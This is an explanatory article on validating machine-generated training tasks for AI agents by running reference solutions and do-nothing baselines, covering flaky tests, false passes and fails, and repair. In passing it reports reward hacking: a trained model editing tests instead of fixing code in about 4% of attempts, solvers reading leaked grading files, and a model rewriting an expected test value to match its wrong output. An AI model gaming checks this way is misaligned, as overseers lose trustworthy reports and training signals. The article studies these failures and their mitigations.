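# Validating machine-generated training tasks by running them

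## What a generated task consists of, and what running it can show

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer by issuing a command, reading the output and issuing another, until it stops. Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks, and each task needs an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Language models now write many of these tasks, along with the programs that mark the results. Developers with tens of thousands of machine-written tasks cannot read them all, so they usually vet a task by running it, which means executing the solution that came with it and checking whether the marking program accepts the outcome.

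### The task package

A generated task has four parts, which together make up its *task package*. The *instruction* describes the job in plain language. The *starting environment* is the machine on which the work takes place, usually a container. A container is an isolated system with its own files and programs, which software can rebuild from a recipe any number of times. The *reference solution* is a script that does the job. Authors also call it the oracle solution or, where the job is to repair code, the gold patch. The *verifier* is a program, usually a set of tests, that inspects what an attempt leaves behind and returns a score.

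*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four components for Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for agents that work on the command line. The documentation of Harbor, a task format shared by several projects, defines a task by only its instruction, environment and test script. An agent can attempt a task that has no solution attached, but the builder then has nothing to run to show that the task can be done.

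The example from here on is a small terminal task, counting the ERROR lines in a log file by day.

| Part | Usual file | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | instruction.md | "Count the ERROR lines in app.log by day and write the counts to report.csv, under the header date,errors. Leave the log as it is." |
| Starting environment | environment/Dockerfile | A container that holds app.log and the ordinary command-line tools |
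| Reference solution | solution/solve.sh | A few lines of script that pick out the ERROR lines, group them by date and write the file |
| Verifier | tests/test.sh | Four checks of equal weight: app.log is unaltered; report.csv exists; its header is right; its counts match stored values |

Four checks is a realistic number. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) reports an average of 4.27 tests per task, though *FACET* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports an average of 22.77. The script, however, is unrealistically short. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) reports that the median reference solution was 374 lines long in the last of its fifteen rounds of task-writing.

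### Runs and rewards

A *run* is one attempt at a task from its starting state, and a *trajectory* is the record of its steps. The *solver* is the model that makes the attempt without seeing the reference solution or the verifier. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe, the software creates a fresh container and gives the solver the instruction. The solver can then read files, run commands and change anything in its workspace. Once it stops, the software runs the verifier on the container. The verifier checks only the container's final state, so a solver can count the log lines with a shell one-liner or a Python program and get the same score.

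A solver can read anything in its container that its permissions allow, so hiding the verifier takes some care. Prime Intellect, which hosts training tasks for agents, found that some published task sets leave the tests readable there. Its engineers hide the tests and restore them only for scoring, as the company's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) explains.

The score is the *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means full success. In the example, each check is worth 0.25. A report with the right header and a wrong count for one day earns 0.75. A solver that does nothing earns 0.25, because the log is still unaltered. Any reward strictly between 0 and 1 is a *partial reward*. To avoid partial rewards, a builder can have the verifier return 1 when every check passes and 0 otherwise.

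### Why language models write the tasks

Price is the main reason to generate tasks by machine. In early 2026, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments for the research organisation Epoch AI, and several said one task typically sells for $200 to $2,000. Cheng and colleagues spent 17 cents in model charges per finished task: 1.5 cents to write it, about 8 to build its environment and about 7 to record a run of it. Li and colleagues reported a cost of roughly 5 cents per task. Human-made tasks therefore cost at least a thousand times as much, although this somewhat overstates the saving because their buyers also pay for quality control by people.

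A task costs more than its purchase price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, and they point out that cheap, poor tasks may waste that money.

Prime Intellect has gathered 23 public task sets containing about 365,000 tasks: some 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in the terminal and 137,600 in web search. Many of these come from real projects rather than from language models; one set draws 32,079 tasks from code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. Generation can quickly produce a set of similar size. Starting from 639 existing tasks, Li and colleagues produced 37,484 new ones without a person writing any of them, about a tenth as many as Prime Intellect gathered.

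### A short history

The practice of keeping only what executes predates terminal tasks. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had a model write programming puzzles and solutions, and kept the pairs that a Python interpreter confirmed. A small model trained on a million confirmed pairs solved 38.2% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts, compared with 21.5% after training on a million unfiltered pairs. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, applied the idea to function calling, where a model turns a request such as "what is the weather in Paris?" into a call to a piece of software. They discarded every call that failed to execute. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, put bugs into working Python projects and kept a bug only if it broke at least one test that had passed before. This produced 50,137 repair tasks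 from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's labour.

Each of the 2022 puzzles was a short function, and a solution was any answer for which the function returned True. The function was both the problem statement and the verifier, so the two could not disagree. Haluptzok and colleagues chose this form because English descriptions are ambiguous and hard to verify. Later tasks lack this advantage. A terminal task has an English instruction and a separate verifier, and much of the trouble with validation comes from mismatches between them.

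### Two uses in training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories. The developer has a capable model attempt the tasks, selects some of the trajectories, and trains another model on them. The developer uses the verifier only to help select the trajectories.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model being trained makes the attempts itself. It runs the same task several times, the verifier scores each run, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring runs. If three of eight runs on the log task produce the right counts, the model shifts towards whatever those three did that the other five did not. If all eight earn the same reward, a method that learns by comparing runs gets no training signal from them.

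Barber and Denain found that reinforcement learning is the main use among the people they asked. They say fine-tuning is more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable verifier is hard to get, or when attempts differ too little for comparison. The founder of one environment company told them that laboratories behind the leaders tend to favour fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), says that fine-tuning on successful trajectories gives a model little practice in recovering from a wrong assumption, while reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the outcome may reinforce brittle or unsafe ways of reaching it.

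### Admitting a task and admitting a run

A builder has to decide whether a task is fit for use, and separately whether a particular run of it is fit to serve as a training example. The two decisions are easy to confuse because people often describe both results as "it passed". The builder judges the task package by how its reference solution and verifier behave, while the decision about a run concerns a single trajectory by one solver.

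In the example, the builder runs the reference script, gets a reward of 1 and accepts the task. A solver then attempts it, leaves one day out of the report and gets 0.75. This failure is not evidence that the task is flawed. Builders differ on whether to train on failed trajectories. Shi and colleagues keep only successful runs for fine-tuning, while Cheng and colleagues record the verifier's outcome for each run and keep both successes and failures.

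The number of tasks admitted can be much larger than the number of trajectories selected for training. Shi and colleagues admitted 6,078 tasks but selected only about 1,200 trajectories. Yang and colleagues ran solvers on 8,686 of their 50,137 tasks, and 6,457 of the 17,906 attempts (36%) succeeded. They then kept at most three trajectories per task, because they had seen that too many easy, repeatedly solved tasks made the trained model worse. This left 5,016 trajectories for training.

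Reinforcement learning requires deciding which tasks to accept, but it doesn't need a separate decision to keep or discard each run, because the model's runs on an accepted task enter training and the reward determines what each one contributes. Li and colleagues therefore use all accepted tasks for reinforcement learning but only successful runs for fine-tuning. A task that no solver has yet completed can thus be used for reinforcement learning without adding any examples to the fine-tuning data.

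Both uses depend on the verifier, however, so a fault in it distorts the choice of runs for fine-tuning and the rewards in reinforcement learning.

### What execution establishes

If the reference solution earns full reward in a fresh container, then the container builds, the files and programs that the solution script needs are in place, the script finishes, the verifier runs without crashing, and there is at least one final state that it accepts. If the verifier also rejects the untouched container, then it does not accept everything. Prime Intellect found that a surprising share of published tasks do not meet these modest requirements.

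Shi and colleagues describe how the parts of a task become inconsistent when a model writes them one after another from slightly different assumptions. For example, the script reads a column that the data file lacks, or the verifier checks for a state that the task can never produce. The order of writing matters too. In a small trial that used the same model and checks throughout, Li and colleagues found that an average of 65.9% of candidate tasks passed validation when the model wrote the script and environment first, compared with 41.8% when it wrote the instruction first.

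But the script, the container and the verifier all run without using the instruction. If the instruction in the example specified counts by hour, the reference solution would still earn full reward. Execution alone therefore cannot establish that the verifier measures what is described in the instruction.

A verifier gives a *false pass* when it accepts a result that does not do what the instruction asks, and a *false fail* when it rejects a result that does. One mistake in the reference script can cause both. Suppose that app.log contains an INFO message reading "retrying after ERROR 502", and that the reference script, which produced the stored values, counts every line containing the word ERROR. The reference solution then earns 1. A solver that makes the same mistake also earns 1, which is a false pass. A solver that reads the severity field and counts correctly earns 0.75, which is a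 false fail. Running the reference solution again will not reveal the error, because the stored values contain it too.

Prime Intellect describes the same problem in tasks taken from real projects. The programmer who made the original change also wrote the tests, which often require details such as the exact wording of an error message. An equally correct fix can fail these tests, but running the original change doesn't reveal the problem because it passes its own tests by definition. Solvers can also cause false passes by tampering with the scoring, for instance by editing a test file. One person Barber and Denain consulted said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

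In early work on generating function-calling data, Liu and colleagues had a second language model compare each result with the request, because some calls ran without error but returned something meaningless. Their counts imply that the second model rejected about 6% of the successfully executed calls written by the strongest of four generating models, and about 34% of those written by the model with the highest rejection rate. The second model can also make mistakes, so these are only rough estimates of how often calls failed to meet the request, but they are far too high to treat successful execution as proof of a correct answer.

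For terminal tasks, Li and colleagues make the distinction part of their acceptance rule. Oracle validity requires the reference solution to pass the verifier. Contract validity requires everything the verifier checks to be stated in the instruction or discoverable in the environment, which a person or a model has to judge by comparing the text with the tests. Contract validity protects against false fails caused by hidden requirements, but it does not require the verifier to check everything the instruction asks for. In the example, a verifier that checked only whether report.csv exists would satisfy both conditions and give full reward to an empty file. Li and colleagues' pipeline also includes an audit for such shortcuts.

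## The basic check: run the reference solution and the untouched environment

A task package passes the *basic check* if its verifier accepts what the reference solution produces and rejects the untouched starting environment. Scoring the untouched environment is called the *do-nothing run*, or sometimes a no-op or baseline run. Neither run normally needs a language model, so the check takes little more than machine time and a builder can repeat it.

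### The procedure

Shi and colleagues carry out the check in the following order in FACET, the pipeline behind their 6,078 tasks:

1. Build the container image from its recipe and run the start-up scripts.
2. Start a clean container, copy in the verifier, run it without the solution, and require a reward of 0.
3. Start another clean container, run the reference script there, then run the verifier, and require a reward of 1.
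4. If either run gives the wrong reward, repair the faulty part and repeat the whole procedure, at most five times.

Each run needs its own container because runs leave files and other changes behind. In the log example, a container in which the reference script had already run would still hold report.csv, and the do-nothing run would pass. After a repair, Shi and colleagues likewise always rebuild the task from its recipe and never accept it based on a container they modified while debugging. A tool installed by hand in that container would be missing from the containers that solvers later receive.

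A task that passed this check last month may fail it today, for instance because a package it depends on has changed. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks about faults in running software services, therefore repeats both runs in every experiment. In the reported experiment, the scripted fix scored 1.0 and the do-nothing run scored 0.0 on all 17 tasks.

Some tasks have no solution script. In *WebForge* (2026), where agents work on generated websites, the reference solution is a written sequence of browser actions. A model replays the sequence in a real browser, with a limit of 50 steps, and the task is kept only if the final result strictly matches the stored answer. This catches a step that refers to a button the page never displays. But some failures may come from the model's mistakes during the replay rather than from a flaw in the task.

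### The acceptance formula

Shi and colleagues also state the rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, they accept a task when

B(E) ∧ ¬V(e₀) ∧ (e₁ ≠ ⊥) ∧ V(e₁)

is true. E is the recipe for the environment, and B(E) is true if it builds. The state of the freshly started container is e₀, and e₁ is its state after the reference solution has run. The symbol ⊥ stands for a solution that did not finish. V is true of a state that the verifier accepts; ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

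| Condition | In the log example | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| B(E) | The container starts, with app.log in place | The recipe asks for a package version that no longer exists |
| ¬V(e₀) | The verifier rejects a container without report.csv | The model that built the environment tried out its own script there and left a finished report behind |
| e₁ ≠ ⊥ | The reference script runs to its end | The script calls a tool that the container lacks |
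| V(e₁) | All four checks pass on the script's report | The script writes the header day,count and the verifier expects date,errors |

Partial rewards complicate the do-nothing condition. In the example, doing nothing earns 0.25 because app.log is unaltered. Shi and colleagues require the do-nothing run to earn 0, so they would reject this task. Prime Intellect drops a task only if the untouched environment scores 1.0, so it would keep this one. The two rules agree whenever the verifier returns only 0 or 1. A builder who wants partial rewards can satisfy both rules by requiring an unaltered log for any reward and dividing the reward among the other three checks.

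The reason for the rejection matters too. Suppose the verifier needs the Python package pandas, which the container lacks but the reference script happens to install. In the do-nothing run, the verifier crashes and gives no reward, which looks like a proper rejection. In the reference run, everything passes. All four conditions hold, yet a solver that counts the lines correctly with ordinary command-line tools gets no reward because it never installs pandas. The validation rules of *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks in a game engine, exclude this case by requiring the starting state to fail on the behaviour that the task's author removed. A failure that comes only from a broken test set-up or an unrelated defect does not count. Checking this requires reading the verifier's output as well as its score.

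### Named tests for software tasks

For changes to existing software, builders define the check for individual tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests must fail before the reference fix and pass after it. *Pass-to-pass* tests must pass both before and after it, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. In the log example, the three checks on report.csv are fail-to-pass and the check on app.log is pass-to-pass. The 0.25 score for doing nothing therefore comes from a check that should pass in the untouched environment.

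Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Future*, had models write 200 such tasks for 61 software projects, including the tests and the reference fixes. One task concerns click, a library for building command-line programs. These programs can offer users a fixed list of choices and ignore case when matching them. If one choice was "straße", click accepted STRASSE, because Unicode's rules for ignoring case turn ß into ss. But when completing half-typed words, click used a simpler conversion to lower case, so it suggested nothing for STRAS.

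To validate the task, the software ran the new tests on the unrepaired project, and they failed as required. It then applied the reference fix, which replaces the lower-case conversion with the full Unicode one, and the same tests passed. One of the new tests also checks that completion still works as before when case matters. The rest of click's behaviour had little protection, because the preservation check on this task was static and inspected the code without running it.

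Zhao and colleagues choose pass-to-pass tests from the project's existing tests. They look for tests near the changed code that pass before the fix and do not rely on unstable outside services. This keeps validation fast, but a fix can still break something the selected tests do not cover.

Twenty of the 200 tasks are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. No test of behaviour can fail before a correct refactoring and pass after it, so the fail-to-pass test may have to inspect the structure of the code. Such a test can easily reject correct refactorings that are structured differently from the reference fix.

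### Keeping the grading files out until scoring

The verifier in the log example contains the correct counts, so a solver that could read it could copy them into report.csv and earn full reward without opening the log. If the model that wrote the reference script had taken the counts from the test folder, the basic check would pass without showing that anyone can work them out from app.log. A builder should therefore keep the verifier away from both solvers and the reference solution, and copy it in only when the work is finished.

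Some published task sets have left their grading files inside the container during the task. R2E-Gym, a set of tasks drawn from real code changes, kept its tests in a readable folder there, and the containers of Multi-SWE, which covers seven programming languages, held the grading scripts. Prime Intellect, which hides such files until scoring, considers this reasonable for the original authors' set-ups but unsafe for reinforcement learning, where the model searches for whatever raises its reward.

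Hiding files does not stop an agent from changing the ones it can see. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software tasks. In about 4% of its attempts at a standard benchmark, the model altered the tests or their supporting files instead of repairing the program. The researchers detected these attempts by comparing the changed files with a list of protected ones, and counted the attempts as failures. For SWE-Lego, another set of software tasks, the scoring procedure first restores any test files that the agent has edited. Prime Intellect still calls its measures a mitigation, because grading happens in the sandbox where the agent worked. It plans to move grading to a separate sandbox.

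### Flaky tasks

A *flaky task* is one whose verdict on the same result changes between executions. The log task would be flaky if its reference script collected the dates in a Python set and wrote them out in the set's order, while the verifier compared the report line by line with a stored file. Python varies that order between executions, so with two days in the log, the reference solution would pass about half the time.

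Other causes lie outside the task's own files. When Prime Intellect validated R2E-Gym, most of the 56 tasks it dropped had tests that depended on the network or timing. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports that resetting a recreated site's database could change its randomly generated contents, so stored answers no longer matched.

How a builder repeats the check determines which flaky tasks get through. Suppose a correct reference solution passes each execution independently with probability p. It passes all n executions with probability pⁿ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

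| Chance of passing once | Passes 3 out of 3 | Passes 10 out of 10 | Passes at least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.8% | almost never | 89% |

If a builder keeps a task only when all ten runs pass, a task that passes 80% of the time is kept with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the builder instead retries up to ten times and keeps the task as soon as one run passes, that task is almost certain to be kept, and so is one that fails half the time. Both rules use up to ten runs, so readers can't tell which one a builder used from a report that it "validated each task with ten runs".

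Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times to distinguish broken tasks from flaky ones. A task that fails ten times in a row is almost certainly broken, whereas one success among the failures suggests it is flaky. Prime Intellect also ran further independent passes to catch unstable tasks, and for Multi-SWE it required two passes with the reference fix. A task that succeeds 80% of the time would still pass two single runs 64% of the time.

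Admitting such a task harms training because one in five correct attempts is marked wrong. If a model solves the task correctly in all eight of its attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one is marked wrong. The training algorithm will then favour some correct attempts over others for no reason.

Running the reference solution three times is a common compromise. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) runs it in independent containers and keeps a task only if every test gives the same result all three times. Li, Wang and colleagues used a similar filter to discard 6.8% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, a widely used training set. The true share of flaky tasks is probably higher, since three runs miss about half of the tasks that pass 80% of the time.

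Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. Ten clean runs in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs per task, or some 11 million executions for a set of 37,000 tasks. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 executions per test and reports that even this many do not guarantee finding every rare flaky test.

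The calculation also assumes that executions are independent, but ten consecutive runs on one quiet machine are not independent. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-examined 137 tests that an earlier large study had labelled flaky, executing each up to 100 times on different hardware. Only 62 (45%) gave differing verdicts, and 61 of the other 75 passed every time. Because flakiness can depend this heavily on the machine, a builder learns most by validating on the machines and under the load that training will use.

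Removing the causes often takes less work than adding runs. Li, Wang and colleagues serve software packages from a fixed copy and replay recorded web responses instead of contacting live sites. Shi and colleagues have their verifiers ignore timestamps, generated identifiers and the order of items, unless the task is about them. Ignoring these details would fix the problem in the log example.

### Which part to write first

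The order in which a model writes the parts of a task affects how many tasks pass. A model that writes the instruction first and then looks for a solution, which is the obvious order, may describe a job that the environment cannot support or that has several defensible answers.

Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, start from a worked-out solution path. In their running example, the path filters a delivery log to one region's metal suppliers in one quarter, computes the share of deliveries that arrived on time, finds the required share in a table of company policies, and compares the two. The question and the criteria for a correct answer come next. In the question, a manager suspects that the suppliers are doing worse than last week's report claimed and wants to know whether they are "hitting the mark". The software builds the delivery log and the policy table last, adding misleading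 entries such as a policy with a threshold for a different measure.

AutoGym gets the correct answer by executing the solution path on the finished tables. In the example, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. If the model had proposed a figure while planning the task, it might not have matched the data. The question omits some details by design, so AutoGym also checks that a solver can find each of them in the environment and that no other answer is equally defensible.

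Noronha and colleagues compare their tasks with other task sets, not with tasks from the same pipeline run in the opposite order, so their results do not show how much the order itself helps.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether to write the solution or the verifier first. They gave three versions of FACET the same 100 scenarios. All three built the environment first, and the two that worked in stages then wrote the instruction.

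| Order after the environment | Reached validation | Valid before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, verifier | 99 | 46 (46.5%) |
| Instruction, verifier, solution | 91 | 22 (24.2%) |
| All three in one step | 96 | 36 (37.5%) |

Writing the solution before the verifier worked better than the reverse order. Among the 88 scenarios that reached validation in all three versions, the solution-first order succeeded where the verifier-first order failed on 29, and the opposite happened on 9 (p = 0.0017). The evidence for an advantage over the one-step version is much weaker (27 against 18, p = 0.233), and the table overstates the advantage. In the one-step version, 45 of the 96 tasks had a working reference solution before repair, nearly the same rate as in the solution-first order. The fall from 45 to 36 matches the nine tasks whose verifiers accepted an incomplete solution. Shi and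 colleagues tried incomplete solutions on 95 of the one-step tasks but on only 7 of the 99 solution-first tasks, so the same weakness could have gone unnoticed there.

A higher pass rate is also easier to reach when the verifier's author can see the answer. In FACET, the model writes the verifier after inspecting the state that the reference solution left behind, so it can copy a mistake in the reference script, such as the miscounted ERROR lines, into the verifier. In the pipeline of *CLI-Universe* (2026), one agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither sees the other's output. A solution that passes these tests is better evidence that the task is sound, because the two were written separately from the same specification.

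When independent authors write the solution and the tests, the two are more likely to disagree, and some sound solutions fail as a result. When the same method produced new tests for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the official solutions passed them on 91% of the sampled tasks. A builder who prefers independent authors can therefore expect to lose some tasks, and a lower pass rate does not necessarily mean the tasks are worse.

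### Repairing or discarding a failed task

Of the 7,446 FACET candidates that reached task validation, 2,856 (38%) passed immediately. Another 3,222 passed after repair, bringing the total to 6,078 (82%). More than half of the finished tasks had therefore been repaired.

A model reads the record of the failed run, decides which part is at fault, and repairs only that part. It changes the environment if the container did not build, the solution if the script crashed, and the verifier if a test was faulty. When the environment needs repair, the model also receives the original specification, so that it does not get the container to build by dropping something the task requires.

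That precaution addresses a general weakness of repair, which is that the repairing model is trying to make the check pass and can do so by weakening the verifier. Li and colleagues tell their repairing model to change only what is necessary for the reference solution to pass. Their prompt assigns most faults to the environment or the solution. If a file is missing, for instance, the solution should create it. But the model is also allowed to edit the tests and the task instruction, and running the basic check again cannot show whether the model fixed a faulty test or removed a useful one.

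Discarding failed tasks avoids this risk but requires more candidates. At FACET's first-pass rate, a builder would need about 15,800 candidates instead of 7,446 to get the same number of tasks. That may be acceptable when generating a task costs cents. CLI-Universe discards environments that fail their initial tests, and 33.6% of its candidates remain at the end. That figure is not comparable with FACET's 82%, because CLI-Universe also removes weak ideas before building anything and later removes tasks that an agent can solve without a hint.

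Like Shi and colleagues, Noronha and colleagues repair the responsible part. They add the rule that a solver's failure on an otherwise valid task never triggers a repair. Without that rule, the pipeline would gradually turn hard tasks into easy ones. After three rounds of repair, they kept 297 of 350 candidates in one configuration, 280 of 350 in a more difficult one, and 92 of 100 in a set on reasoning about dates and times.

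The more difficult configuration shows how easily a defective task can be mistaken for a hard one. Noronha and colleagues call a task hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averages a score below 0.30 over eight attempts. Hard tasks fell from 57% of the 350 tasks before repair (about 200) to 39% of the remaining 280 afterwards (about 109). Even if all 70 discarded tasks had been hard, about 20 others must have stopped being hard after repair. A builder who selects the hardest tasks before validating them will get many broken ones.

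### How many tasks survive

Prime Intellect's results show how often tasks in published sets fail the basic check. Most of these tasks come from real software projects, whose tests people had already run at least once.

| Set | Before | After | Kept | Validation described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 98.8% | Reference fix, with failures retried up to ten times |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 97.5% | The same |
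| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85.2% | Reference fix and do-nothing runs |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47.5% | Two passes with the reference fix, and a do-nothing filter |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 19.6% | Whole languages removed for broken images, then two passes with the reference fix |

The percentages can't be used to rank the sets by quality because the requirements differ. R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego kept nearly all their tasks under a procedure with generous retries. Multi-SWE tasks had to succeed twice, and those that earned full reward with no edit were removed. For the terminal set TMax, Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 sandboxes started and completed setup correctly, which corresponds to B(E) alone.

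*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates tasks in which the solver must train a small predictive model and submit its predictions. The pipeline started with 1,200 task designs. For each design, a model had up to five attempts to write a program that creates the data and measures how well some baseline methods do on it, and 1,119 tasks passed this stage. The model then had up to three attempts to write a working scoring program for each remaining task, which left 1,106.

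The last step compares scores. The baseline methods supply four thresholds (median, bronze, silver and gold), which must be in the right order, and gold must beat the score of a dummy submission with random predictions. The baselines thus stand in for the reference solution, and the dummy for the do-nothing run. This comparison removed 194 tasks and left 912, or 76% of the original designs. The two programming stages, which allowed several attempts to get the code running, removed only 94 tasks in total.

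The comparison only requires the dummy submission to score worse than gold, so random predictions could still clear the median, bronze and silver thresholds in an accepted task. They would then earn 0.5 of the reward, in addition to the 0.3 that any valid submission receives. Requiring the dummy to score worse than the median threshold would prevent this.

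## Which flaws pass the basic check, and how often

The basic check tries a verifier on only two results. A verifier can classify both correctly and still reject most correct results or accept most wrong ones. The check also assumes that the reference solution is right. When one model wrote the instruction, the solution and the verifier, nothing outside the task supports that assumption.

### How the parts come to share a mistake

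Suppose the instruction in the log example also requires days to be in New York time, while app.log records times in UTC. An error logged at 02:00 on 4 March happened at 21:00 on 3 March in New York. The model that builds the task leaves out the conversion, so its reference script takes the date straight from each line and counts the error under 4 March. The model then copies the script's counts into the verifier.

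The task passes the basic check. As with the miscounted ERROR lines, a solver that converts the times correctly earns 0.75, while one that forgets to convert them earns 1.

The check is circular here because the builder trusts the verifier for accepting the reference solution, and trusts the reference solution because the verifier accepts it. The two runs show only that the verifier and the solution agree. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software that agents both write and test, where the program and its tests match each other but not the specification. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two pieces of work fail on the same inputs because both rest on the same interpretation. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it does not pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, notes or tests.

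The parts of a task seem to match more easily when the model writes them together. Shi and colleagues compared writing orders and found that mismatches between the parts caused 56.5% of the failures when the model wrote the verifier before the solution, but 13.3% when it wrote the instruction, solution and verifier in one step. The one-step version had more trouble with missing files and dependencies, which may have hidden some mismatches.

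An agent's tests can miss a mistake that they share with the program being tested. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that wrote and tested their own programs for finite element analysis, a method of simulating stress in materials. In 71 of the cases it classified (28.5%), the program and the calculations used to test it shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one of these cases, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong reading in both the program and its tests. Its own tests passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed. In another case, the model replaced the correct expected value in its test with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

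*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates wrong expected outputs from weak inputs. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of their tests, their solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the models generated random inputs but correct solutions produced the expected outputs, the models' solutions passed at most 5% more often. Most of the inflation therefore seems to come from the expected outputs, which the model also gets wrong in the time-zone example.

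A model's tests are not necessarily worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies repairs to programs after a software library has changed. On 23 tasks, tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 13.2% of its own wrong repairs, compared with 2.6% for tests by a separate writer. This gap doesn't show that the model is especially blind to its own errors, because a weak model also writes weak tests for other models' repairs. On the 21 tasks for which every model had usable tests, a model's tests let through an average of 16.1% of its own family's wrong repairs and 18.7% of other families'. The sample is small, but the result suggests that using a capable model to write the tests matters more than using a different one. It doesn't rule out a problem in pipelines like FACET, where the verifier's author inspects what the solution produced, because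 the models in the study all used a prompt designed for a "blind" test writer.

The basic check is much more informative when the solution and the tests come from different sources. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote test suites for 164 short programming problems that already had trusted solutions. The trusted solution passed only 21% of the suites. Another 9% of the suites crashed, and the remaining 70% ran properly but the trusted solution failed them. One suite required an error message for malformed input, which the problem never mentions. The basic check would have caught all of these failures. But if a model then adds the error message to the solution, the check passes, and solvers are tested on a requirement they were never told about.

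### Four kinds of flaw

| Flaw | In the log example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check too little | The verifier checks the header and the number of rows but not the counts | False passes |
| The tests demand unstated details | The verifier accepts only rows in descending order of date | False fails |
| The instruction omits or contradicts what the verifier tests | The instruction asks for New York days and the stored counts use UTC days | False fails, and false passes for solvers that make the same mistake |
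| The solver can see the solution | A finished report for the same log lies in another folder | Full reward without the work |

All four versions of the task can pass the basic check. In the last one, the do-nothing run still fails because the finished report is not where the verifier looks.

**Tests that check too little.** A verifier may leave part of the instruction unchecked, or test it on too few cases to catch a partial solution. Li and colleagues sampled their accepted tasks and measured the share of each instruction's requirements that had a matching check. The median was 0.42 in the first round of task-writing and 0.57 in the fifteenth and last. These tasks had met the conditions of both oracle validity and contract validity, neither of which covers missing checks.

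**Tests that demand unstated details.** A verifier must keep some things from the solver, so its builder needs a rule for what can be hidden. *Relic* (2026) allows hidden test instances but not hidden requirements. If the instruction asks for a program that handles all valid JSON files, a JSON file that the solver has never seen is a fair test. If the instruction asks for JSON and CSV support and the verifier also tests YAML, the verifier has added a requirement. A test also adds a requirement if it accepts only one exact wording when the instruction merely asks for an error log.

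Solvers can also learn requirements from the environment. For example, a test can fairly check a naming convention that every file in a project follows, even if it isn't in the instruction.

**Instructions that omit or contradict what is tested.** An omission and an overly strict test are often the same flaw. If the verifier requires rows in descending order and the instruction doesn't mention it, the builder can add the requirement to the instruction or drop it from the verifier. The right choice depends on what the task is meant to train. A contradiction is worse, because the solver that reads the instruction most carefully does worst. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro that specifies the layout of a table of contents down to single spaces. The instruction shows one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests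 require two, so a solver that follows the instruction exactly fails by one character.

**Solutions visible to the solver.** Hiding the verifier doesn't help if the starting environment reveals the answer. In *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote about 15,000 terminal tasks and checked its own work in a running container, including for leaked answers. A solver then produced 5,004 runs that passed all tests. In a second review, a model removed 1,783 of these runs (36%), mainly because comments in the supplied code or overly complete example outputs had made the task easier, or because the run was too short to teach much. The paper does not give separate counts for these reasons, so 36% is an upper limit for leaks among the passing runs.

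The program that the task is about can also be the leak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions generated terminal tasks built around a "black box", a program whose behaviour the agent had to work out from the outside, but the agent could open the program file and take it apart.

### Why the check cannot reveal false fails

The reference solution produces the only result in the basic check that is supposed to be correct, and the builder keeps the task only if the verifier accepts that result. An admitted task therefore cannot show a false fail in its own validation. This applies to generated tasks as well as to the mined ones that Prime Intellect describes.

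In the notation of the acceptance formula, e₀ is the untouched state and e₁ is the state after the reference solution runs. Let C be the set of final states that satisfy the instruction and A the set that the verifier accepts. False fails are states in C but not in A, and false passes are states in A but not in C. The basic check confirms that e₁ is in A and e₀ is not, but it does not confirm that e₁ is in C. If e₁ is not in C, as in the time-zone example, the reference solution used to validate the task produces a false pass.

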